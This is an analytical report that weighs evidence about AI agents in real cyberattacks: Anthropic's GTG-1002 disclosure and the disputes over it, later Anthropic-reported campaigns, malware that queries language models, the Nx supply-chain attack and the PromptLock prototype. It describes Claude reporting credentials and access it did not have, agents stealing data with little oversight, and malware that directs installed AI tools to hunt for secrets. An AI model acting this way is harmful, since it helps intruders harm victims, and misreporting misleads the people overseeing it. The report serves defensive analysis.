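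At least in this example, Claude created the new account without separate approval, although a defender might notice a hidden account. It also downloaded the data before the operator approved the exfiltration. Anthropic writes that the download went to a "local system" but does not specify whose. If the system was inside the victim's network, the operator was deciding whether the data left. If it belonged to the group, the data had already left and the operator was deciding what to keep. Elsewhere Anthropic says the decision covered the "scope and retention" of the data, which fits either reading.

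Anthropic's records show that far more text went into Claude than came out during the sorting of stolen data, as one would expect if it was reading files rather than writing explanations for a person. This is good evidence that Claude did the reading. It doesn't show how well Claude judged the files' intelligence value, because only the group could assess that.

Documentation, the sixth phase, was entirely automatic. Throughout the campaign, Claude kept structured notes on the services, credentials and data it had found, how it had exploited each system, and how far the attack had progressed. One operator could take over from another by reading these notes. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term work. Anthropic's estimates do not include the labour of any such teams.

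### How much of the work people did

The two timed examples allow a rough calculation of the human share of the time, which is the operator's minutes divided by the operator's and Claude's combined minutes. Pairing the shortest review with the longest AI run gives the lowest share, and pairing the longest review with the shortest run gives the highest.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Smallest human share | Largest human share |
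|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Database extraction | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4% | 14.3% |

The extremes are probably misleading. If longer jobs needed longer reviews, the human share was 3% to 4% for exploitation and 4% to 5% for the database.

Anthropic estimates that, across the whole campaign, the AI carried out 80 to 90% of "tactical work" and people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". This human share is higher than most of the range in the examples, but the figures measure different things. The examples cover two stretches of work in which Claude could run for hours, while the estimate also includes choosing targets and directing the model. The estimate also measures effort, and an hour of a person's effort is not equivalent to an hour of work by a program that can make several requests a second.

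The 10 to 20% cannot be a share of actions either. In the shorter summary published with the full report, Anthropic estimates perhaps four to six critical human decisions per "hacking campaign", which seems to mean the operation against one target. At its peak Claude made thousands of requests. Even if all 30 operations had needed six decisions each, the total would be 180, and most of the operations failed before they reached the later gates. The human share of actions would be a few per cent at most, unless the operators sent Claude many more messages than the decisions Anthropic counted.

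Anthropic bases its estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but doesn't show the calculation. Its staff have described the result in several ways. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham said Claude automated 80 to 90% of "campaign tasks". In his spoken testimony, he described the figure as the share of work that had previously required people. These shares could be quite different, since one long task may take more labour than 50 short ones. He also estimated, preliminarily, that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Ten out of 11 is 91%, close to the top of the range, but that figure compares Claude with the staff the group would have needed without AI.

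None of these figures seems to include the work of building the framework. Anthropic lists the human tasks as starting each operation and authorising the important steps, and Klein said people had built the framework beforehand. If a group reused it against hundreds of targets, the building work per target could be small. With 30 targets and a few weeks of use, it may have been a large part of the total human effort.

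Claude's longest unattended run in the examples is six hours. Klein told CyberScoop that the usage logs showed the group working mostly from nine to six and not at weekends, and Graham said that it took lunch breaks. An agent that needed no human input could have kept working through lunch and overnight. If those hours describe Claude's activity as well as the operators', it needed approval often enough that its work stopped when they left their desks.

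Anthropic first put the request rate at thousands per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. An ordinary script could match the corrected rate, so the speed points to a language model only when combined with the varied tasks and the large amounts of text that Claude read.

### False findings and the need for review

Claude overstated and invented findings. According to Anthropic, it reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that in some attempts Claude reported access to an internal system it had not entered.

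Such errors do more damage in an agent framework than in a chat, because each task builds on the results of earlier ones. A false report of access can send other sub-agents to search a server that nobody has entered. An operator who reads an invented password in the notes may plan around it. Errors can also reach the team's superiors, as when the team gives them a public document as a stolen secret. Anthropic concludes that the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, and it regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein said the exaggerations were why humans reviewed the work. At the checkpoints, he said, operators told Claude to continue or stop, or asked whether it was sure.

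A simple program can catch some of these mistakes, for example by trying a credential to see whether it works. The framework already had a similar independent check for exploits, which relied on a response from the target instead of Claude's own report. Claude also tested credentials systematically during the campaign, so it is odd that it reported credentials that didn't work. Either it skipped some tests or it misreported the results, and Anthropic does not explain which. It is harder to check automatically whether a document is secret or worth stealing, because the answer depends on what the group already knows.

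Anthropic gives no error rate, so it is unclear how much work the operators needed to do to check the agent's results. In two to ten minutes, an operator could read and approve a summary, but could hardly validate hours of work by an agent that often exaggerates. The operators may have checked most results at other times, which would help explain why Anthropic's estimate of human effort for the whole campaign is higher than the examples suggest. Or they may have checked little and accepted the failures.

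More reliable models would reduce the need to check credentials and claims of access, but they would not necessarily remove all the human approval gates. An intelligence service would still have reasons to decide for itself which government to spy on and whether a particular theft is worth the risk of discovery.

### MITRE's catalogue entry

Version 19 of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, released on 28 April 2026, lists the campaign as C0062. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, attributes it to an espionage group with a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording, and breaks it into 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Nearly all the detail comes from Anthropic's report of November 2025, so the entry organises Anthropic's claims without independently confirming them. Its summary could mislead a hurried reader, because it describes lateral movement and exfiltration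 "at approximately 30 entities" when only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

Six of the 26 techniques fall under Discovery and five under Reconnaissance. MITRE classifies mapping the network's layout as Reconnaissance, although Anthropic describes Claude doing this in a network the group had already compromised.

None of the techniques comes from the Lateral Movement tactic, even though MITRE's summary lists lateral movement among Claude's actions. The closest is Valid Accounts, the use of genuine credentials, which ATT&CK places under other tactics. Lateral Movement techniques are probably missing because ATT&CK classifies them by method, and Anthropic's November report described which systems Claude reached but not how it logged in remotely. Guru and colleagues, who had access to Anthropic's records, later counted 30 techniques, including SSH, across 13 of the 14 tactics then in use.

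They also argue that a list of techniques does not capture what was unusual about the campaign. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's scale of AI-related risk, yet dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques. GTG-1002 differed in how it chained the techniques together through an agent. ATT&CK has no identifier for that kind of chaining or for an authorisation gate. The MITRE entry ties only one human approval to a particular technique, the one before exfiltration.

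## Doubts about the GTG-1002 report, and what providers have reported since

Security researchers were disputing Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 by the day after its publication. Some called it marketing. Others accepted that hackers had used Claude but complained that Anthropic had given them almost nothing they could verify.

### Missing indicators and unnamed victims

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations can look for in their logs. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote in a post that CyberScoop quoted. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a researcher who goes by djnn listed what such reports normally include, including tool names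 and the dates of phishing emails, and concluded that outsiders could verify little of this one.

*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that a company that finds the tools or servers from a reported attack in its own logs can infer that the same group attacked it, but that GTG-1002's other possible victims could not make that check.

Klein replied for Anthropic that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He told CyberScoop that Anthropic did not want to share them with the general public, but CyberScoop did not report a reason. Graham testified under oath to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company had also notified affected organisations and shared indicators with rival AI laboratories. Some defenders therefore got the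 information, but companies outside these arrangements still had no indicators to search for. Beaumont also complained that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that detections for them already existed. If so, the lack of new indicators is less serious than it sounds, because defenders could have noticed much of the activity without them.

Indicators also let outsiders test whether an account is true. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one the security firm Volexity published in October 2025 about UTA0388, a group with suspected links to China. Volexity included technical indicators and explained why it believed the group used language models. Its reasons included the group's nonsensical decisions and the tempo and variety of the group's campaigns.

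Anthropic also named no victims, so reporters could not check its account with them. MITRE's catalogue entry relies on Anthropic's report, and so did Congress. The committee cited the report when it asked Anthropic to testify, and described the operation as "partially autonomous" in the title of its announcement, House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Josh Brecheen, one of the subcommittee chairmen, went further at the hearing and said that complex attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction". Graham stated that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. His oath adds some weight to the account, but he was describing his own company's investigation. Nobody has answered the objection that the account lacks independent confirmation.

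### Ordinary tools and few successes

Anthropic and its critics agree that the group's tools were ordinary. Graham testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic argues that the group got its capability by connecting common tools to a model, and that other groups could do this too because they can get the same tools.

heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, a security professional, calling the case a "marketing stunt". Card thought the alarm was misplaced, complaining that most organisations still have weak passwords and unpatched servers, which attackers defeat with simple scripts. That is a reasonable argument about where to spend a security budget, but it isn't evidence against Anthropic's account. Cheap automation would also make weak passwords more dangerous, since more attackers could test more of them.

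Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, compared with "what could have been done with standard tooling". A scanner catalogues a network equally fast whether Claude or a person starts it, so the fair comparison is between Claude and a skilled person using the same scanner. Any time Claude saves must come from the work between running tools, such as reading the scan, choosing which service to attack and working out what a stolen credential gives access to.

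Anthropic's answer is its estimate that the work would have taken a team of about ten people, but neither Klein nor Graham explained how the company reached that number. Easterly also asked how often people had intervened, where the model had hallucinated and how reliable its output was. Anthropic's two timed examples and its list of authorisation gates partly answer the question about intervention. The company has given no error rate or examples of failed runs, so the questions about hallucination and reliability remain open.

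Murray suggests that Claude's unreliability may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. Early coverage obscured how few did, with CyberScoop first reporting that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, which is the number Anthropic gave for targets. But a low success rate doesn't show that the method was poor. In Anthropic's exploitation example, the operator spent at most ten minutes. At that rate, 30 attempts would take five hours of a person's attention, which is little time to spend for access to one government agency. The full amount of work was certainly greater, because someone had to build the framework and check Claude's false claims.

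Anthropic has not published two facts that would settle how much the low success rate matters: how often a skilled human team gets into similar organisations, and why most of the attempts failed. Claude's errors, the targets' defences and Anthropic's account bans could each explain the low rate, but they would have very different implications for the next campaign.

### The percentage and the corrected request rate

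The figure of "80 to 90%" still has no stated denominator, and Graham repeated it to Congress without showing how the company had counted.

Anthropic only partly corrected the request rate from thousands per second to several per second. The full report gives the lower figure in its main text, but its summary still mentions "physically impossible request rates", and the corrected rate is impossible only for a person typing. Anthropic also writes in the main text that the tempo "proves" an autonomous model did the work, but the corrected rate doesn't support so strong a claim.

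The error may also affect the estimate of 80 to 90%, which Anthropic based partly on the operation's tempo and the volume of requests. Anthropic corrected the rate but left the estimate unchanged, which is right if the mistake was only in the wording. It doesn't say whether its analysts had used the wrong rate to make the estimate, in which case they needed to recalculate it.

### Anthropic's interest, and the hackers' choice of Claude

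Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He told Chris Murphy, a US senator, in the same reply that people who wanted "regulatory capture", or rules that favour the companies asking for them, were manipulating him. The Stack also reported that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the repair.

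Anthropic had something to gain. It ended its report by urging security teams to use AI for defence, a service it sells, and Graham used his testimony to support limits on China's access to advanced chips. As immediate steps, he asked for government testing of models, more sharing of threat information and better tools for defenders. None of these would ban open models, although compulsory testing could burden whoever releases them. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, since it was giving its Llama models away.

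These interests are a good reason to demand better evidence, but they don't show what the hackers did. Anthropic also disclosed things that an advertiser would normally leave out, including that its safeguards had failed and that Claude had invented results. A sceptic could reply that the report is still good publicity because it suggests that Claude is capable enough for spies to use.

Other critics doubted that a Chinese state group would have chosen Claude. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why hackers from a country doing so well in AI had to use Anthropic. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group could have built something privately, and suggested that it wanted Washington to notice. But Graham testified that the group had spread its work over many accounts and routed it through a network that disguised its origin, which suggests that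 it was trying to avoid detection. He thought the group had probably picked Claude for its ability to write code and act as an agent. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, because nobody has published the operators' own reasons.

### A suspected Russian group and hotel WiFi

In November 2025, Anthropic predicted that other hackers would adopt GTG-1002's techniques. In a September 2026 report on activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the company wrote that the operating model had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". The hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. This time it published technical indicators for several cases.

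One case concerns GTG-20006, which Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

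Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. CyberScoop wrote in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. The count is also imprecise, since Anthropic writes elsewhere that the group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies alone. The confirmed thefts include mail from at least eight organisations.

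The group automated its work outside victims' networks most thoroughly. AI workflows chose and registered web addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust these workflows' instructions.

The model had less independence inside the networks. It ran commands on victims' systems, harvested credentials and moved laterally, but Anthropic says it did so "under the actor's direction". In the largest intrusion Anthropic describes, the group used stolen VPN credentials to take over the central account server of a North African government technology authority, then copied more than 300,000 national identity records. Control of such a server can open much of an organisation's network, so this case is more informative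 about lateral movement than the databases in the GTG-1002 case. Anthropic doesn't say which steps the model took there or how detailed its instructions were.

Outside reports support part of the case. According to Anthropic, GTG-20006 compromised at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels, redirected guests' traffic to its own servers and offered them malware. Microsoft (2026) had described this activity six weeks earlier, under the name CaptiveCrunch, and attributed it to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. According to Microsoft, the sub-group began AI-assisted phishing in February 2026 and started redirecting traffic in early May. The security firm ReliaQuest had reported some of the same activity on 23 July.

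Anthropic is therefore not the only source for the hotel operation. Microsoft also wrote that the hackers used AI to support "a significant portion of these operations", and judged from the consistent, detailed comments in one malicious program that its author might have used AI to write it. But Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so its statement about AI may draw on their records. Microsoft didn't say how the work was divided between the hackers and the models, or describe an AI agent moving through anyone's network, so Anthropic is still the only source on lateral movement in this case.

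### A Chinese-speaking team and its agent swarms

GTG-10007 resembles GTG-1002 more closely. Anthropic describes it as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha. Two were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic doesn't tie the team to a government agency, but says the team's collection of public documents matched state intelligence priorities.

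The team targeted about 50 organisations. It routinely ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided reconnaissance and post-exploitation work (work after a break-in) among many sub-agents running in parallel. The framework stored target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. In each round of reconnaissance, agents searched for a target's exposed systems and compared possible entry points with known vulnerabilities. They saved their findings to the shared memory, extending the target list for the next round.

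Some of this work ran unattended, with a group of 13 agents collecting documents from public websites on a schedule and other agents looking for software flaws around the clock. In one month, one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances, the devices that connect and protect an organisation's network. "Possible" is Anthropic's word, so some may not be real flaws. GTG-1002's activity, by comparison, had largely followed office hours. The difference is partly due to the task, since an agent that studies a program in the team's own laboratory can fail repeatedly overnight without alerting a victim.

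People were more involved in the work inside victims' networks. Anthropic writes that the operators took part in the intrusions themselves, especially where they had entered with weak or stolen credentials. The agent then carried out the full loop of internal discovery, credential harvesting and lateral movement by listing the machines it could reach, gaining further rights, collecting credentials and data, and using them to get to the next machine. Anthropic doesn't say how many machines the agent moved through or how often an operator redirected it.

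The team did this hands-on work only against victims in China, including an education-technology company and a retailer. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia, apparently without a similar hands-on intrusion. The figure of 50 targets is therefore a poor estimate of how many networks the agents moved through.

### From one token to a whole cloud environment

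GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for a group of criminals who are suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one intrusion, they started with a single stolen developer token, a digital key that lets software sign in on a programmer's behalf, and had full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment about three hours later. In another, they began stealing data in bulk within hours of gaining access.

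Three hours gives a company very little time to notice and cancel a stolen token. But the figure measures how long the escalation took, not how much of it the AI did on its own. Anthropic doesn't break down those hours or estimate how long a skilled person would have needed. The intruders also took a different route from one through an office network, gaining rights over accounts and cloud services without necessarily moving from computer to computer.

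Anthropic is more explicit about another breach, in which an affiliate broke into a software provider and used that foothold to extract data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents "performed nearly all of the work", but, as with "80 to 90%", it doesn't say what it counted, and one script can copy thousands of tokens. The case does show that a single intrusion can affect many organisations when a provider has access to its customers' systems.

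The operators typically gave the model a broad goal, such as using a certain credential or retrieving data from a list of targets. The model examined the environment, then wrote and ran scripts until it had finished. The operators may often not have understood the systems they were stealing from. They also stole victims' keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Traffic sent with a stolen key at first looks to the provider like a legitimate customer's, which makes detection and counts of malicious accounts less reliable.

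### How far the method has spread

Anthropic's evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Anthropic makes. By August 2026 it had found suspected state hackers, criminals and a lone hacktivist using agents for substantial parts of their intrusions. The hacktivist, a French speaker, attacked European political parties and media, using sub-agents for reconnaissance before and after signing in. This is a wider range of people than in 2025, but they didn't all use GTG-1002's operating model. GTG-10007 divided work among agents in a comparable way, whereas Anthropic compares the ShinyHunters affiliates' methods to "vibe hacking", which it had contrasted with GTG-1002 in November 2025. GTG-20006 used AI to orchestrate its preparations but directed the model's movement inside networks itself.

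There is also no evidence that these groups copied GTG-1002. Their designs may be similar because the same products had become available to all of them. Anthropic mentions PentAGI, a public agent framework for attacking systems, which provides much of the necessary software. Klein had called building the framework the hardest part of GTG-1002's system, so a free one removes a large share of the human work.

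Anthropic writes that people stayed involved in the new cases by choosing targets and reviewing exfiltration. GTG-1002's operators had also approved exploitation before it began, but in at least one of the new workflows people no longer did. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, ran an open-source testing platform whose agents looked for flaws in live web applications and exploited them without supervision. The same criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and failed in every attempt to access an unreleased Claude model.

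None of this gives a rate of adoption. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and investigated all of them itself. The best available count is still the 54 of 832 banned accounts, or 6.5%, that had used Claude for lateral movement. Those bans cover a full year, so they mix early chatbot users with later agent operators. Quarterly figures would show whether the share was rising, and Anthropic could calculate them from the same records.

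## Malware that asks a language model for instructions on the victim's machine

In 2025, analysts examining malware samples found several programs that contained prompts for a language model. Ordinary malware carries fixed commands for tasks such as finding files or listing accounts. These programs replace some of those commands with a description of the task, send it to a model and run the commands it returns.

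### What the design changes, and what it costs

The design could help with internal discovery in two ways. A model can write commands to suit the machine, so the malware's author doesn't have to prepare a version for every system. It can also pick out useful results from the commands' output, such as the payroll file in a list of 500 file names. But it can do neither unless the program sends it information about the machine. A program that sends the same prompt from every machine and never sends the results back to the model uses it only to write code, and isn't an AI agent in the sense used here.

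The language model generates the commands only when the malware runs, and they may differ each time, so antivirus software can't search the file for them. Analysts can instead search for the prompts, in which the malware's author often states their aims in plain English.

However, the attacker depends on a connection to a model. A company may block that connection by allowing traffic only to approved AI services. A commercial provider can also revoke the attacker's access key, which is partly why the experimental malware in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) uses models that anyone can download. Running a model on the victim's machine would avoid the connection, but the smaller of the paper's two models takes up about 14 GB, compared with about 10 MB for the malicious program. The attacker also can't test the code in advance, because the model writes it during the attack.

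### LAMEHUG

On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The senders posed as ministry officials and attached a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, links the emails to the Russian state group APT28 with "moderate confidence". APT28, also known as Forest Blizzard, is one of the five groups that Microsoft and OpenAI cut off in February 2024.

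Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) calls the same program PROMPTSTEAL. It was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in live operations. The program posed as an image generator while it sent prompts in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder, a freely available model, through the AI platform Hugging Face, probably using stolen access keys.

Google published two of the prompts. One was a request for commands to collect details of the computer's hardware, running processes, services, network and Active Directory domain. The other was for commands to copy Office, PDF and text documents from three of the user's folders. The program ran the commands the model returned "blindly", in Google's word, and sent the collected data to the attackers.

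A fixed script could have done all of this. The prompts already named the kinds of information, the folders and the place to store the results, so the model only had to supply the Windows commands. Nothing in Google's description suggests that the malware sent the results back to the model, so the model couldn't have picked out the more important documents. The published prompts don't support the claim by Splunk, a security software company, that LAMEHUG harvests credentials and adapts its behaviour in real time. They contain no request for passwords, though some of the copied documents may have contained them.

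APT28 may have wanted the concealment or may have been testing the method. Google found newer versions that changed how the program hid itself and communicated, so someone was still developing it. Neither Google nor SSSCIP reports how many machines ran LAMEHUG or how often the model's commands failed.

### The Nx compromise

Programmers use Nx to build JavaScript software. It is downloaded 4.6 million times a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing key to release several versions that contained malware.

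Much of the malware was conventional, fixed code that collected the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and access tokens for GitHub, where programmers store code, and npm, the public library that distributes Nx. The malware also checked for three AI coding tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and instructed any it found to list files that might hold secrets. It then uploaded the results to a new public repository, or code folder, in the victim's own GitHub account. Because the malware used AI tools already installed on the machine, the attackers needed no model or access key of their own. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* cites a researcher who saw this as an evolution of "living off the land", the use of trusted programs already on a victim's machine.

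*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, a cloud security company that helped victims respond, reports that over 1,700 users had secrets published. Wiz obtained the data from more than a thousand of these cases and examined how well the AI search had worked. About half the victims had at least one of the three tools, but some tools had no credit or no working login. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the Gemini requests failed because the tool could read only its own working folder. In many other cases, the tools searched only the Nx folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attackers used three different prompts during the attack, and one change of wording led to more refusals.

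Wiz concludes that the AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked secrets in code, found an AI tool on only a third of the compromised systems. The malware tried to use an AI tool on 366 systems, and the tool wrote the list of files on 95 of those (26%).

These two results are similar but probably measure different things. Wiz found stolen files in 250 of more than a thousand cases, and that total seems to include victims who had no AI tool. If so, the tools produced something on nearly half the machines that had one, well above GitGuardian's 26%. The companies also stress different causes of failure. GitGuardian suggests that many tools refused, while Wiz's breakdown shows that ordinary settings and misdirected searches also stopped many of them.

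The AI search added very little to what the attackers stole with fixed code. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the roughly 20,000 files the search produced, while the attack as a whole leaked over 2,000.

### PromptLock, a research prototype

The day after the malicious Nx versions appeared, the Slovak security firm ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload files for antivirus programs to check. It said at the time that it considered the program a proof of concept and had not seen it in an attack.

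NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* identifies the program as the prototype that Raz and his colleagues had built at New York University's engineering school. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it, and that ESET did not know where it came from. On 3 September ESET added a correction to its article but maintained that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". That may be true of the program's design, but the samples are not evidence that criminals had built or used such ransomware.

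The study is more informative than the announcement because it measured each phase. Raz and colleagues assumed that an intruder already had the program running on a machine. They tested the program on a Windows PC, a company server and a small computer that stood in for an industrial controller. For each machine they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files and planted ten sensitive files, such as tax returns or password lists, in each set. They used two of OpenAI's downloadable models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. After each piece of code ran, the program sent the log back to the model, which checked the result and suggested corrections.

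The table shows the share of runs in which each task succeeded, with a range where results differed across the three machines. The study's "reconnaissance" is internal discovery on a single machine.

| Phase | Task | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Describe the machine | 100% | 90–100% |
| Reconnaissance | List the user's files | 100% | 100% |
| Leverage | Pick out the sensitive files | 90–100% | 70% |
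| Leverage | Extract their contents | 10–40% | 90–100% |
| Launch | Choose a form of attack | 100% | 100% |
| Launch | Steal files (PC) | 70% | 50% |
| Launch | Encrypt files (server) | 90% | 80% |
| Launch | Destroy files (controller) | 100% | 90% |
| Notify | Write a ransom note | 100% | 100% |

Any script can list files, but picking out the sensitive ones takes judgement. The paper's figures for that task conflict. It says a run succeeded only if the model found all ten planted files, but by a count of individual files, the larger model found 83% of them on the PC, 78% on the server and 48% on the controller. It can't have found all ten on the controller in every run, so the file count is the better guide. The researchers suggest that controllers were harder because their important files are often configuration data, whose value isn't obvious from the name.

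The larger model usually refused to write code that would open the sensitive files. This did little to protect the victim, because the program continued to the next task. In one recorded run, the model identified nine of the ten files, refused to extract their contents, and then wrote working code that encrypted all nine. The smaller model refused less often but made more mistakes. Its code worked in eight runs, but followed the encryption method correctly in only one of them. Attackers could adjust their decryption tool for most of these errors, but in rare cases a victim who paid might never recover the files.

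Nobody directed the program after it started, but the researchers had written the prompts, fixed the order of the phases and limited the model to three forms of attack. They had also decided which form suited which machine, so the perfect score for choosing an attack means that the model's choices matched theirs.

### How common such malware is

Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware families with "novel AI capabilities" that it detected in 2025, and classed three of them as observed in operations.

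| Family | What the AI part does | Google's status |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to mislead AI security tools | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Requests commands to collect system details and documents | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools on the victim's machine to search for secrets | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Has Gemini rewrite the malware's own code | Experimental |
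| PROMPTLOCK | Requests code for file discovery, theft and encryption | Experimental |

Fewer criminal programs consult a model during an attack than the list suggests. FRUITSHELL's prompts are aimed at defenders' AI systems and don't request instructions. PROMPTLOCK is the New York University prototype, though Google's table describes it only as a proof of concept. PROMPTFLUX's developer had switched off the function that replaces the program's code, and Google found no ability to compromise a network or device. The program also relied on a hard-coded Gemini access key, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

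That leaves PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT. Google doesn't mention Nx, but its description of QUIETVAULT closely matches the Nx malware, including the theft of GitHub and npm tokens and the upload to a public repository. If QUIETVAULT is the Nx malware, Google's list contains only the two real-world cases described above, and in both a fixed script could have done most or all of the work.

Google nevertheless wrote that the programs marked "a new operational phase of AI abuse", though it acknowledged that the technique was "still nascent". The evidence better supports the second description. Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still referred to "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept", and described hackers' gains in the last quarter of 2025 as productivity gains. The number of malware families is also a poor measure of use, because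 one family can infect one machine or thousands, and analysts can count only the programs they find.

### Discovery on one machine and movement to the next

LAMEHUG collected details of the Active Directory domain and sent them to the attackers. These details would help an intruder choose where to move next, but the attackers had to make any such move by other means. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) lists nine discovery techniques for the program and none for credential access or lateral movement.

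PROMPTFLUX was built to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Its author programmed this in advance, as the makers of NotPetya did, and used the model only to disguise the code. Raz and colleagues excluded privilege escalation and movement between machines from their prototype. They suggest that others could add exploits to it, but did not test this.

The Nx attackers came closest to lateral movement. From 28 August they used stolen GitHub tokens to get into victims' accounts and make private repositories public, so a token from one programmer's computer could expose an employer's code. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories and found more than 11,000 working secrets in them. Neither company explains why the counts differ.

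According to Wiz, the attackers did this with an ordinary Python script, and neither company reports any use of a language model at this stage. GitHub had quickly removed the first public repositories, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later, which gave the attackers plenty of time.

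## Intrusions by AI agents as incident responders reconstructed them

LAMEHUG and the other malware of 2025 used a language model on one machine at a time. On 28 November 2025, an intruder, apparently with a model's help, moved between accounts in a company's cloud systems and gained administrator rights within minutes. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, written for the security company Sysdig, Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed the attack from the cloud service's logs. They infer the use of AI from the intruder's behavior and the code left behind, and cite no prompts or records from an AI provider.

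### Administrator rights in eight minutes

The victim used AWS, Amazon's cloud service. People and programs there act as users, which have lasting credentials, or take on roles, which grant permissions for a single session. Lateral movement in such a system means moving from one user or role to another, often without accessing another computer.

| Hours and minutes | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
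| 0:00 | Took a user's credentials from storage that the victim had left open to the public |
| 0:06 | Failed to take on two administrator roles, then took on three others |
| 0:08 | Gained an administrator's access, after first picking a user who had no such rights |
| 0:11 | Created a new administrator account |
| 0:58–1:51 | Ran AI models 13 times at the victim's expense |
| 1:00 | Took over two more users |
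| 1:05–1:35 | Searched through stored secrets, databases and other services |
| 1:42 | Rented a powerful machine for AI work, then shut it down after five minutes |
| 1:51 | Lost access |

The eight-minute figure starts from the theft of the first credentials, so it excludes the time spent finding them. The victim had also made the intrusion easier by allowing the compromised user to read most of the account's settings and change some of its programs. The route from those permissions to administrator rights was publicly documented.

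The timeline lists nothing between 0:11 and 0:58. An agent working alone would have had no obvious reason to stop for 47 minutes just after it obtained full rights. A person may have been reading the results, or the timeline may omit some of the intruder's actions.

Brucato and Clark write that the intruder moved across 19 "unique AWS principals", counting five users and 14 sessions. But the 14 sessions involved only six roles, some of which the intruder took on several times, so there were 11 distinct identities, including one the intruder had created. They list no successes in the organisation's other cloud accounts, and an attempt on its central management account failed.

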